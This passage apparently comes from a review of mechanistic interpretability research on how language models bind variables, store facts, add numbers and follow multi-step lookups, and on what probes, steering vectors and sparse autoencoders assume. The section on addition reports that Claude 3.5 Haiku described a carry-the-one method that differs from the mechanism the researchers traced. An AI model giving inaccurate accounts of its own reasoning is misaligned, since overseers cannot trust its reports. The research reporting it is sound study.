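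The identifiers resemble symbols in that they don't depend on the words they link, but comparing them is still a matter of degree. When Feng and Steinhardt moved one identifier close to the other, accuracy in a smaller LLaMA model fell to about 50%, the chance level for choosing between two people. Feng and Steinhardt found identifiers in every sufficiently large model they studied, but also found a different mechanism in one question-answering task.

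### Following an address

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced a multi-step lookup, mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model must answer what one of them believes a container holds. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. The vector at "coffee" receives copies of the marks for Carla and the cup, which serve as its address.

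When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the last token receives copies of the same marks as pointers. Attention matches these pointers with the address and retrieves the mark "second drink". Another lookup uses this mark as a pointer to retrieve "coffee". Prakash and colleagues call each of these steps a lookback. An induction head passes a token's identity only to the next position, whereas a lookback copies a reference both to the position that holds the information and to the position that will need it. They suggest that this helps because a model processes the story before the question.

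To test the account, they ran the model on a second story with the characters and objects in the opposite order and new drinks. The correct answer to the same question was now "tea", the first drink mentioned. In an interchange intervention, they then copied the last token's vector from this run into the original run. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model consistently answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The copied vector must have carried something like "first drink", which the model then used to find the first drink in the original story, "beer".

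Another test used stories that state whether one character can see the other. Replacing the vectors of that statement changed the model's answer only up to about layer 23, and replacing the vectors of the question and answer changed it only after layer 31. Between these layers, the answer changed only when both sets of vectors were replaced. We would expect this if the statement held an address and the question held a pointer that had to match it. Prakash and colleagues could not determine exactly what information this lookback retrieves.

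The pointer matches an address if the two have a large dot product after the head's weights have transformed them, even if they aren't identical. The match is therefore a matter of degree, although the model uses the result as a reference. With two characters, the pointer only has to match the right address better than one other. We therefore can't tell from these stories how precise the addresses are.

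### Longer lists

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used lists of up to 20 groups, such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea." They tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on ten tasks, though only two models did all ten. Earlier work had suggested that models find an answer by its group's position in the list. Gur-Arieh and colleagues proposed that models also use a lexical signal, which locates the answer through the word in the question that shares its group, and a reflexive signal, which points directly at the answer word.

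The reflexive signal makes sense because tokens cannot attend to later tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the vector at "Tim" cannot contain "tea", so a search for "tea" cannot match that vector. But the vector at "tea" can contain a pointer to "Tim", which the model can retrieve and follow.

To separate the signals, they used a second text, "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", and asked what Ann loves. They copied the last token's vector from this run, just before the model retrieved the answer, into a run on the original list. Each signal then led to a different word:

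| Signal | What it carries from the second text | Answer in the original list |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | Second group | jam |
| Lexical | Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | pie | pie |

In the smallest model, with 20 groups, the positional signal almost entirely determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers, and many of the others came from groups close to the one it indicated. The lexical and reflexive signals favoured a single group much more sharply.

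This is consistent with Feng and Steinhardt's finding that moving words' positional encodings had little effect on binding. "Position" here means a group's number in the list, which the model has already stored in the words' vectors.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the signals in a formula that scores each group. The score is the height, at that group, of a bell curve centred on the positional signal's group, plus a bonus if the lexical signal indicates the group being scored and another if the reflexive signal does. The formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's, where 1 means identical. Replacing the bell curve with a sharp peak lowered this to 0.85. A sharp positional signal alone gave 0.44, worse than the 0.50 for treating all groups as equally likely. These tests deliberately made the signals conflict. In ordinary text they agree, so a sharp signal can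 correct a blurred one.

They also checked that the reflexive signal was a pointer to the answer and not the answer itself. They changed the second text so that Ann loved cod, which wasn't in the original list. The copied vector did not make the model answer "cod", as if it pointed to a word that wasn't in the original text. When they copied the vector one layer later, after the model had retrieved the word itself, the model did answer "cod".

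Distance between the groups also weakened the lookup. With 10,000 tokens of filler between them, the positional signal nearly disappeared for every group in the first half of the list except the first, and the lexical signal lost influence too. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long inputs.

### Variables that refer to other variables

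Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a 12-layer transformer on 17-line programs. A program might contain the lines *b = 8*, *q = b* and *z = q* among irrelevant assignments, and end by asking for the value of *z*. Chains of assignments like this one had up to four steps. The trained model gave the correct answer for more than 99.9% of new programs.

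Wu and colleagues replaced the number at the start of a chain and traced where the change had an effect. Between layers 6 and 9, the effect moved along the chain from the right-hand side of one line to the right-hand side of the next. One attention head contributed to both the second and the third step, which suggests that the model uses similar representations at each. The number moves forwards towards the question because earlier lines cannot receive information from later ones, whereas a conventional program would start from *z* and follow its pointers back to 8.

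Variable names and numbers also occupied separate parts of the vectors, much like an address and its contents. Swapping only the 10 directions most related to numbers changed the answer as predicted in 92% of cases, and swapping the 26 most related to variable names did so in 87%.

The model learned a shortcut before it learned this procedure. Its accuracy was about 12% for the first 800 training steps, then rose to 56% as it learned to answer with a number from the first or second line, and much later to 99%. Even then, if the answer was on the first line, the model's early layers often sent the number straight to the last token. The evidence is also weaker for four-step chains, where the traced effect disappeared after the second step although the model still answered correctly.

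*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a similar result by Brinkmann and colleagues, who found "deduction heads" that move information up a tree one level per layer, across several consecutive layers. A network that advances one step per layer will run out of layers on a long enough chain. It could continue by writing an intermediate result as text, since each new token gives it another pass through the layers.

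### Rules about arbitrary words

In the previous tasks, the model retrieves a particular word or number. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied rules that apply to any words. A prompt might give "cat dog cat" and "pen sun pen", then "tree box", which the model should complete with "tree". They call this pattern ABA, and they call the pattern in which the second word repeats ABB. Llama3-70B completed 95% of these prompts correctly from two examples.

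Researchers identified three types of attention head that work in sequence when a transformer continues a pattern in which the third word of each example repeats the first. Symbol abstraction heads compare the third word with the earlier words by similarity. When they find a match, they copy mainly the matching word's position, so the result represents "same as the first" regardless of the word. At the end of the prompt, symbolic induction heads use these results to predict that the next word will also be the same as the first. Retrieval heads then find the first word of the unfinished example and copy it, which resembles looking up a variable's value.

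Removing the most important heads of any one type quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero. Removing the least important heads in the same layers had this effect only when almost all the heads were gone. The symbolic induction heads were largely different from ordinary induction heads, with a correlation of 0.13 between the scores for the two roles. But the outputs of the first two types still contained some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest this might explain why a language model's reasoning can depend on the subject matter even when the logic is the same.

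In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) partly replicated these results in small transformers trained from scratch. They found symbol abstraction heads but not the other two types. Instead, their models applied the rule by rotating the vector at the final position.

To measure how abstract a model's rule was, they used the average difference between its vectors for ABA and ABB to try to replace one rule with the other. When models with a vocabulary of 50 words had just learned the task, this never changed their answer to the one the other rule gives. With 500 or more words, it nearly always did. More varied training data therefore produced more abstract rules, although models with small vocabularies also developed them after much longer training.

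A plain MLP without attention passed the same test in all five runs, and Li and Webb conclude that abstract rules don't require a transformer. The test shows that one direction stands for the rule across different words and affects the answer, but since an MLP can also pass it, it doesn't show how a network fetches the word. The MLP received only five words, each with its own input weights, so it didn't have to search a list of varying length. Li and Webb leave open how the MLP implements its solution.

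### Symbols, or approximations to symbols?

Yang and colleagues interpret their findings as symbol processing that a network has learned. On this view, such abilities need symbols, as Fodor and Pylyshyn argued, but a network can learn the machinery that some thought had to be built in. The lookback results also fit this reading, because the mark "first drink" gave access to "beer" in one story and "tea" in another, which makes it a symbol token in Newell and colleagues' sense.

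These mechanisms may instead only approximate symbol processing. Yang and colleagues themselves think the model probably implements an approximate version of their three steps. Griffiths and colleagues argue more generally that symbolic systems describe the problems that people and networks solve, while networks show how a mind might solve them approximately. They expect networks to have something in common with symbolic systems without simply implementing them.

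A lookup that uses graded matching can still behave much like a symbolic one. The voltages in a computer chip also vary continuously, but each circuit restores its output to a clean 0 or 1 before passing it on. Softmax can do something similar for a lookup. A small error in the query hardly changes what the head retrieves if the right key scores far above the others, but if several keys score almost equally, the error affects the output and carries into later layers.

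When the positional signal errs in the middle of a 20-item list, it tends to lead to a neighbouring group, whereas a faulty computer address would lead to an unrelated one. This is expected from a graded code, in which nearby positions have similar patterns. The lexical and reflexive signals behave more like exact references, and a model that combines all three can still find the right item when one signal is imprecise.

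## How does the format of stored knowledge change what a network can compute from it?

The lookups in the previous section retrieved answers from the prompt. A language model can also complete "The capital of France is" when the prompt doesn't contain the answer, so the answer must come from its weights.

### MLP layers as key–value memories

About two thirds of a transformer's parameters are in its MLP layers. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that these layers work like a lookup table. The weights into each neuron form a key *k*, and the weights out of it form a value *v*. For an input vector *x*, leaving out the biases,

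mᵢ = ReLU(kᵢ · x)

output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …

This resembles attention, but the keys and values are fixed after training instead of coming from the prompt. The coefficients *m* also don't have to add up to 1, so many keys can match strongly at once, or none. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) credits this idea to the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer.

Geva and colleagues examined the keys and values in a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer. For each of 160 sampled keys, they found the 25 training passages that activated it most. Graduate students then looked for patterns in these passages and found at least one for every key. A key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television shows. Lower layers generally responded to particular words and upper layers to topics.

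To interpret a value, they converted it into a ranking of possible next words, then checked whether the top word matched the one that followed the passage that activated the key most. The words almost never matched in the first ten layers, but they matched for up to 3.5% of neurons in the layers above. Random guessing would succeed 0.0004% of the time, so the upper values do carry information about the next word. Some are very specific: one value's top word was "part", which came next in 92% of the 50 passages that most activated its key, as in "owing in large part".

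However, the layer as a whole blends hundreds of partial matches rather than looking up a single entry, much as the rules about feathers and swimming combined to produce an answer about the gull. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, or roughly 400 to 2,000 of them. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top word was not the top word of any of its neurons.

Later researchers kept the formula but often changed the unit of analysis. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still presents knowledge retrieval as one interpretation of an MLP layer. But in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues point out that single neurons typically perform many unrelated functions, so they analyse features learned by a second network instead.

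Theorists often simplify the layer to a single matrix W, like the grid that held the directory's family links. W is the sum of answer ⊗ question over all stored pairs. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) explains that such a matrix works as a lookup because the embedding vectors are nearly at right angles to one another.

### Links that work in one direction

Multiplying W by a question's vector returns the answer, and multiplying it from the other side by the answer's vector would return the question, just as the grid for "dog bites man" could be read from word to role. But a network layer multiplies from only one side, so it can't extract the reverse link even though the weights contain it. Similarly, the directory's father field leads from John to Robert in one step, but finding Robert's children means scanning every record.

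Language models show a related failure called the reversal curse. Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported in 2023 that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". For example, a model that learned from text that John's father is Robert may be unable to name Robert's son.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that the shorthand "A is B" can be misleading. "A robin is a bird" does not imply "a bird is a robin", so a model that rejects the second sentence has made no mistake. A fair test of the reversal curse needs a valid inverse relation, such as "son of" for "father of" when the child is known to be male.

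The failure to recall facts in reverse could mean that models don't understand inverse relations, or that left-to-right training stores a link in only one direction. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) tested these explanations by training models on a controlled set of facts, and its results support the second. When the training data contained both orders, accuracy was nearly the same forwards and backwards. The paper also cites evidence that order matters less for language models that don't generate text from left to right.

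Reversing the training text also helps. *Improving LLMs' Learning for Coreference Resolution* (2025) describes two such methods from 2024, one that reverses the text token by token and one that reverses the order of longer segments. All these remedies train the model on the second direction too.

### Links or positions

Storing each link separately also makes long chains slow to follow, because each step needs its own lookup. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, call this format associative memory. They contrast it with geometric memory, which gives related items similar vectors. In their simplest forms, the two formats score how strongly item *u* leads to item *v* as follows:

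associative: u · (Wv), where W is the sum of u ⊗ v over all linked pairs

geometric: u · v

Suppose three paths lead out from a central root, each with three nodes: a₁, a₂, a₃ on the first, b₁, b₂, b₃ on the second, and c₁, c₂, c₃ on the third. The task is to name the node next to the root when given the end node of the same path. For example, the answer for a₃ is a₁.

In the associative format, the ten nodes have vectors at right angles to each other, and the matrix links each node to the one before it. Looking up a₃ in the matrix returns a₂, and looking up a₂ returns a₁. Recovering this three-node path takes two lookups, one after the other, and a path of *n* nodes takes *n* − 1.

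In the geometric format, the root is at (0, 0), and the paths point away from it at 120 degrees to one another. The nodes on each path are at distances 0.4, 0.8 and 1:

| Path | Next to the root | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (0.4, 0) | (0.8, 0) | (1, 0) |
| b | (−0.2, 0.35) | (−0.4, 0.69) | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| c | (−0.2, −0.35) | (−0.4, −0.69) | (−0.5, −0.87) |

The dot product of a₃ with a₁ is 0.4, while its dot products with b₁ and c₁ are −0.2. A single round of comparisons therefore finds the right node, however long the paths are. But this layout makes individual links harder to identify, because a₁ has a larger dot product with a₃ (0.4) than with its actual neighbour a₂ (0.32). Adding dimensions can restore the exact links.

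A network can work out such positions even though its training data contains only the links. Let A be the matrix with a 1 for each linked pair and 0 elsewhere. The ℓth power of A counts the routes of ℓ steps between every pair of nodes. It has the same eigenvectors as A (the directions A only stretches), but each stretching factor is raised to the power ℓ. If one direction's factor is twice another's, that direction counts 32 times as much after five steps. The leading directions, those with the largest factors, therefore carry most of the information about distant relations. The positions in the table are the two leading directions of a closely related matrix, rounded and rescaled, leaving out one that gives every node the same value.

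Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested the task on much larger graphs, with up to 10,000 paths. They trained a 12-layer transformer on every link, in both directions, and on complete paths for 75% of the end nodes. Then they asked it for the paths to the remaining end nodes. The hardest part is the first node after the root, because a random guess would be right only once in 10,000 tries. On graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, the model predicted this node with up to 100% accuracy, even when the path training covered only that node. When the graph was in the prompt instead of the weights, the same kind of model did no better than chance, even on graphs with at most 20 paths.

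The vectors explain this success because each end node's vector was closer to the vector of its own path's first node than to those of other paths' first nodes. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues froze the token vectors so that training could not rearrange them, the model failed the task even after 50,000 passes through the data. They regard this as preliminary evidence that associative memory can't easily support such chains.

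They could not explain why training produces geometric memory, and they rejected four possible reasons:

- The path training might encourage it. But it also appeared in models trained only on the links.
- The model might lack room for separate links. But one theoretical result says that an MLP layer with at least m² weights can store about m² links between fixed vectors of *m* numbers. With *m* around 400, that is 160,000 links, and a graph of 50,000 nodes has about 100,000 counting both directions.
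- Separate links might be harder to learn. But in small, wide networks they took two training steps, while the geometry took about a hundred.
- Separate links might take more space. But for graphs like these, they need at most about twice as many bits.

The result also depends on training. In one small network, larger starting vectors and a low learning rate produced purely associative storage, and raising the learning rate made it more geometric. The format therefore can't be inferred from the architecture. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect that transformers mix the two formats, because the positions transformers learn are less tidy than those of a simpler network that has no room for a separate table of links.

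On the large graphs, training on forward links alone failed whether the model had to give the path forwards or backwards, even though the symmetry of geometric memory (u · v = v · u) might be expected to prevent the reversal curse. The missing reverse links may have harmed the geometry or only the model's ability to use it. On very small graphs, training on one direction was enough for a geometry to form.

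These were small and medium-sized models trained on abstract graphs, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues don't claim that the results extend to natural language. If the results do extend, editing a single fact could be difficult, because moving one item changes its relation to many others. A model might also infer links that don't exist, as the high score for a₁ and a₃ suggests.

### Two codes for a sum

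Numbers have regularities that arbitrary links lack, so a network can compute more of its answers instead of storing them. Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59. They used attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another on a single prompt.

The model works on two parts of the problem in parallel. One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" lead to "the sum is near 92". The other path finds the last digit. A feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" leads to "the sum ends in 5". The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, the answer. The size estimate can be wrong by up to 4 without changing the result.

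The last digit comes from a learned table. A full addition table for numbers below 100 would need 10,000 entries, but a table for last digits needs only 100. The model uses these entries in many contexts. For example, the feature for 6 and 9 was also active in astronomical records and academic citations. In one citation, the journal's volume number was 36 and the year before its founding was 1959, so the publication year was their sum, 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

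Claude did not describe this method when researchers asked how it had got 95. It wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

A table stores each of its 100 entries separately, but a network with a periodic code can use the pattern among them. Suppose the digits 0 to 9 are spaced 36 degrees apart around a circle. Then 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. Adding the angles gives 540 degrees, or one full turn plus 180. This is the position of 5, the last digit of 15. A helix adds a height that increases with the number, so the angle gives the last digit and the height gives the rough size.

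Periodic codes have their own cost. Adding two angles requires multiplying coordinates, since

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

A weighted sum can't multiply two inputs, so the network must approximate products with its non-linear units. A unit that responds to one particular pair of angles would look just like an entry in a lookup table, so finding a feature for "6 and 9" doesn't rule out a periodic code in earlier layers. Noroozizadeh and colleagues cite several studies that found geometric codes in networks trained on arithmetic.

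### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey and colleagues also gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas. The Texas features and features for "capital" together activated features that promote the word "Austin".

Lindsey and colleagues tested whether Texas was a real intermediate step by suppressing the Texas features and activating the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". Suppressing the Dallas features made it name other state capitals, and suppressing the features for naming a capital made it give answers that weren't capitals. Claude also used a shortcut that bypassed Texas, at the same time as the route through Texas. Lindsey and colleagues chose this example because their method worked on it. They say the method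 gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

Shortcuts make two-step recall hard to measure. Dallas and Austin often appear in the same texts, so a model could learn to associate them without using Texas as the intermediate step. Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore exclude questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training (*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*).

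Another solution is to invent the facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained existing models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts and then asked questions that combined two facts. The models failed when both facts were invented, but could succeed when only one was.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found a likely reason in an 8-layer transformer that they trained from scratch. It learned every fact individually, but only some of the facts also appeared in two-step training questions. They then tested it on new combinations:

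| First fact used in two-step training | Second fact used in two-step training | Result on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Eventually perfect |
| No | Yes | Improved later in training |
| Yes | No | Near chance |
| No | No | Near chance |

The result depended on how the model had learned the second fact. The model finds the intermediate item (Texas, in the earlier example) by about layer 5, so the upper layers have to supply the second fact. But when the model learns a fact on its own, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into an output. The fact that Austin is the capital of Texas is then stored only in layers that the two-step computation has already passed by the time it needs that fact.

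A program can read any record in computer memory at any step, but a transformer may need a copy of the same fact at each depth where it could be useful. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this by training only the upper layers on the missing facts, which substantially improved performance in the two failing cases. They also made the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four, so that the network in effect ran the same layers twice. It then answered all four kinds of question reliably.

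This was a small network with artificial facts. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether the steps in large language models follow layer order in this way.

Two-step questions can be hard even when the facts are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens of general text. Each prompt listed the birth years of three people and matched each of three other people to one of them born in the same year. The models had to give the birth year of someone in the second group, and none reliably did better than the 33.3% expected from guessing. By contrast, the 12-layer transformer that Wu and colleagues trained on short programs followed chains of up to four assignments almost perfectly. Transformers are therefore well able to follow two steps, but have difficulty learning to do so from ordinary text.

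### Fixed depth and written steps

The number of layers sets a harder limit on longer chains. If a network stores links in its weights and follows one per layer, a 12-layer model could follow at most 12 links before producing a token, and only if every layer held the links it might need.

This limit applies when the model stores the links separately and follows them one by one. With geometric memory, one comparison replaced the whole chain. When the links are in the prompt, the model could also use the doubling method from the parallel search for John's ancestors, because attention can work on every position at once. Using that method, 12 layers could in principle follow 4,096 links.

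Training may not find such solutions. Noroozizadeh and colleagues note that transformers can easily express long chains of lookups but have difficulty learning them. If training rewards only the final answer, a network that has learned nine of ten steps may score no better than one that has learned none, so it gets no signal to guide small improvements.

Most formal results on this difficulty show only that some function in a large class is hard to learn, not that any particular one is. Recent proofs show that gradient descent has difficulty learning one specific function, parity, which is whether a list contains an odd number of 1s. This implies that some tasks that chain together information in the prompt are hard too. Noroozizadeh and colleagues leave open whether any of these proofs apply to knowledge in the weights.

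Writing out intermediate steps lets a model do more computation in sequence, because it runs through all its layers again for each token. A 12-layer model that writes 50 tokens can perform 600 layers of computation in sequence. If the training text includes the intermediate steps, the model also gets feedback on each one, which helps it learn.

Writing down an intermediate step also makes stored facts easier to reach. Once the model has written "Texas", the word enters at the first layer, and "the capital of Texas" is a one-step question. The lower layers can answer it with the fact they learned, so the upper layers don't need their own copy. This would explain why models trained on two invented facts often combine them correctly when they write down the intermediate answer, but fail when they have to answer immediately. Running the layers twice has a similar effect, except that the network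 passes a vector to the second run instead of a word.

The word carries much less information than the vector, but choosing a word removes small errors, much as clean-up does in a holographic code. If the vector for "Texas" is slightly wrong, the model still writes "Texas", and the next step starts from that word, without the error. A larger error produces a wrong word that later steps may rely on. If each step is right 99% of the time and the model never corrects a mistake, a chain of 50 steps is right only about 61% of the time.

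Extra tokens let a network compute more steps in sequence only if they carry earlier results forward. Noroozizadeh and colleagues added blank "pause" tokens after the end node in their graph task, and the model learned faster. These tokens give the network more positions to compute in, but the model doesn't generate them, so they don't carry results from the top layer back to the bottom.

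## What do interpretability methods assume about format, and what do they miss?

The evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses Texas as an intermediate step between Dallas and Austin consists of features, which researchers found by training a second network designed to describe the model's activations in a particular format. Other interpretability methods also assume a format. If the model uses a different one, a method can miss information that is present or find parts that the model doesn't use.

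### The linear representation hypothesis

Most current methods assume that an activation vector *h* is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature:

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_M a_M

Under the linear representation hypothesis, the directions *a* are fixed and the strengths *z* depend on the input. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) adds that the strengths are never negative and that no input needs more than *K* of the *M* features. Because of superposition, *M* can be larger than the number of dimensions.

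*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a weak form of the hypothesis, that networks represent some features as directions, from a strong form, that they represent all features this way. Plenty of evidence supports the weak form, including directions for sentiment, political perspective, and the latitude and longitude of places. This evidence doesn't establish the strong form, which a single counterexample would refute. The problem with the weak form is that no counterexample can refute it, because a defender can always reply that the feature wasn't one of the "some".

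Lee and colleagues therefore propose testing narrower claims, each naming a model, a place in the model, a feature and a dataset. Each claim should also specify whether it concerns formation (a weighted sum can recover the feature) or use (the model's output depends on the feature). Results vary with these details. One set of word vectors completed 75% of the analogies ("*a* is to *b* as *c* is to what?") in one test but fewer than 30% in a larger one. In two language models, researchers found linear relations between items that often occur together in training text, such as countries and capitals, but not between items that rarely do, such as companies and their chief executives.

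The main proofs that training favours linear representations apply only to the last layer, but experiments usually find the clearest linear representations in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise describes a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. For example, stretching an activation space along one axis doesn't change which properties a weighted sum can read, but it changes which directions are perpendicular. A hypothesis about reading features would therefore still hold after the stretch, but one about angles might not.

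### Linear probes

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations, leaving the network itself unchanged. For each possible answer, it computes

score = w · h + b

and it chooses the answer with the highest score. A probe presupposes that the property is explicit in the sense used earlier, so that one weighted sum can extract it. If so, the probe shows where in the network the property becomes easy for later units to read.

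A probe can fail to find information that a network does represent. Researchers trained a transformer on lists of moves in the board game Othello and then tried to read the board from its activations. Lee and colleagues recount that probes for whether a piece was black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%.

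Anyone who knows whose turn it is can work out a piece's color from whether it belongs to the mover or the opponent. A piece is black if it is the mover's and Black is to move, or if it is the opponent's and White is to move. No weighted sum of ownership and turn can pick out these cases, just as no weighted sum of color and shape can pick out things that are either red and round or blue and square. The first probes failed because the researchers had trained them to detect a piece's color instead of whether it belonged to the mover.

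A successful probe can also mislead, because the network may not use the information the probe finds. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang et al., 2026) cites one study in which models encoded linguistic properties that their training task didn't require, and another in which a probe's accuracy didn't correspond to how much the property mattered to the model's behaviour. To find out whether a network uses a property, researchers have to change or remove it and check whether later computations change as expected.

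### Steering vectors

Steering makes such a change by adding a vector to the activations while the network runs:

h′ = h + αv

Steering adds a vector α*v* to a model's activations, where the number α sets the strength. A common choice for *v* is the average activation on texts that have some property minus the average on texts that don't. Steering assumes that the property has the same direction in every context and that later layers use it. When researchers increased the activation of a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model's output turned towards the bridge. This showed that the direction affects the output, which a probe alone couldn't have shown.

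The best direction for reading a property may not be the best one for changing it. Wattenberg and Viégas cite several studies that found such differences and suggest a possible cause. Suppose a layer adds a transformed copy of the previous token's vector to each token's vector:

tᵢ′ = tᵢ + Atᵢ₋₁

If *v* stands for toxic content, then *Av* indicates that the previous token was toxic. The last token of a prompt is often a harmless function word, so a probe trained only on last tokens could find *Av* and predict toxicity well. But if the next word depends more on the current token than on the previous one, subtracting *Av* will have little effect. Steering effectively would require subtracting different amounts of *v* and *Av*.

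Steering with one vector may also change only part of a property. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that many high-level properties are approximately linear, but cites work suggesting that refusal and truthfulness take up several dimensions. Steering may therefore be weak because the researchers chose the wrong direction or because no single direction is enough.

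Even if changing a component has a large effect on a network's behaviour, that effect doesn't show what the component computes. Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance (changing the component changes the behaviour) from causal role (the operation the component performs). When researchers remove attention heads from a language model, later components partly compensate, by amounts that vary with the input, so the measured effect also depends on the rest of the network.

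### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and steering start from a property that the researcher has chosen. A sparse autoencoder instead tries to find the features without labels. It converts an activation vector into a longer list of feature strengths and then reconstructs the vector from them:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training minimises the squared difference between the activation *h* and its reconstruction ĥ, plus a penalty on the sum of the feature strengths, which keeps most of them at zero. A common variant drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest strengths. The method assumes that each activation is a sum of a few directions from a fixed set. If so, the autoencoder can recover those directions. An early success was a feature for words beginning with "w" in Pythia-70M, a small language model.

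The sparsest description of a network's activations can differ from the one the network uses. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes by adding one of three colour vectors to one of three shape vectors, with all six at right angles to each other and of length 1. A sparse autoencoder could learn these six vectors as features, or it could learn nine features, one for each combination. Either set reconstructs every coloured shape perfectly. The sparsity penalty grows with the total strength of the active features. With the six features, a red circle needs two strengths of 1, a total of 2. With the nine, also of length 1, it needs a single strength of √2, or about 1.41. The penalty is therefore lower for the nine combinations, if the autoencoder has room for them.

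The nine-feature catalogue doesn't list "red" as a property that red circles and red squares share. If the training data contained no green squares, the catalogue would also have no entry for them, although the network could represent a green square by adding two vectors it already has.

Trained dictionaries do change with their size. Patrick Leask and colleagues reported in 2025 that features from a larger autoencoder can often be broken down further, as when a feature for Einstein split into features that included "scientist" and "Germany". Hu and colleagues cite this work for the conclusion that sparse features are not a unique decomposition of a model's activity. They also cite a 2026 result that individual features can differ between autoencoders trained from different random starts, although the features' subspaces recur. The coloured shapes show how this is possible, because the six-feature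 and nine-feature dictionaries describe the same vectors with no entry in common.

This instability is a reason not to treat any one dictionary as the list of the network's basic parts. The features can still be useful. A feature for red circles, for example, can help researchers predict or change what a network does with red circles.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder describes a vector at one point in the network. A transcoder has the same form but is trained to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, so it can approximately replace the layer's computation. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the outputs of several later layers. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* gives an example in which features for Michael Jordan and for sport combine into a feature for a discussion of basketball.

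Attribution graphs, like those for Claude's addition, connect such features. In the simplest case, feature *s* contributes to the weighted sum of a later feature *t* by

contribution = z_s (d_s · e_t)

where d_s is the direction that *s* writes and e_t is the direction that *t* reads. If *s* has a strength of 3 and the dot product is 0.5, it adds 1.5. The graph also includes contributions that attention carries between positions, and error terms for whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce.

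The method assumes that the MLP layers compute by combining sparse features. If they do, the graph gives a sequence of steps that researchers can test, as they did by replacing Texas with California. If the transcoder has learned combinations instead of their components, the graph can resemble a lookup table even when the layer computes its answer from separate parts.

The basic method also takes the attention weights on the prompt as given. It can show that information moved from one token to another, but not why the attention head attended to the source token. This is a serious omission for the lookups described earlier. In the story about Carla and the cup, a graph could trace "coffee" to the answer without showing how the pointer matched the address.

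### The order of 2, 1, 7

Even a list of the right features can leave out how they fit together. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, give the example of a network that reverses the sequence 2, 1, 7. A plain sum of number features loses their order, as it did with words, so 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1 would have the same sum and the network couldn't reverse both correctly.

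One solution is to have a feature for each pair of number and position, such as "2 in first place". With 20 numbers and six positions, this takes 120 features, whereas storing numbers and positions separately takes 26 vectors. A list of pairs also doesn't capture that "2 in first place" and "2 in second place" involve the same number.

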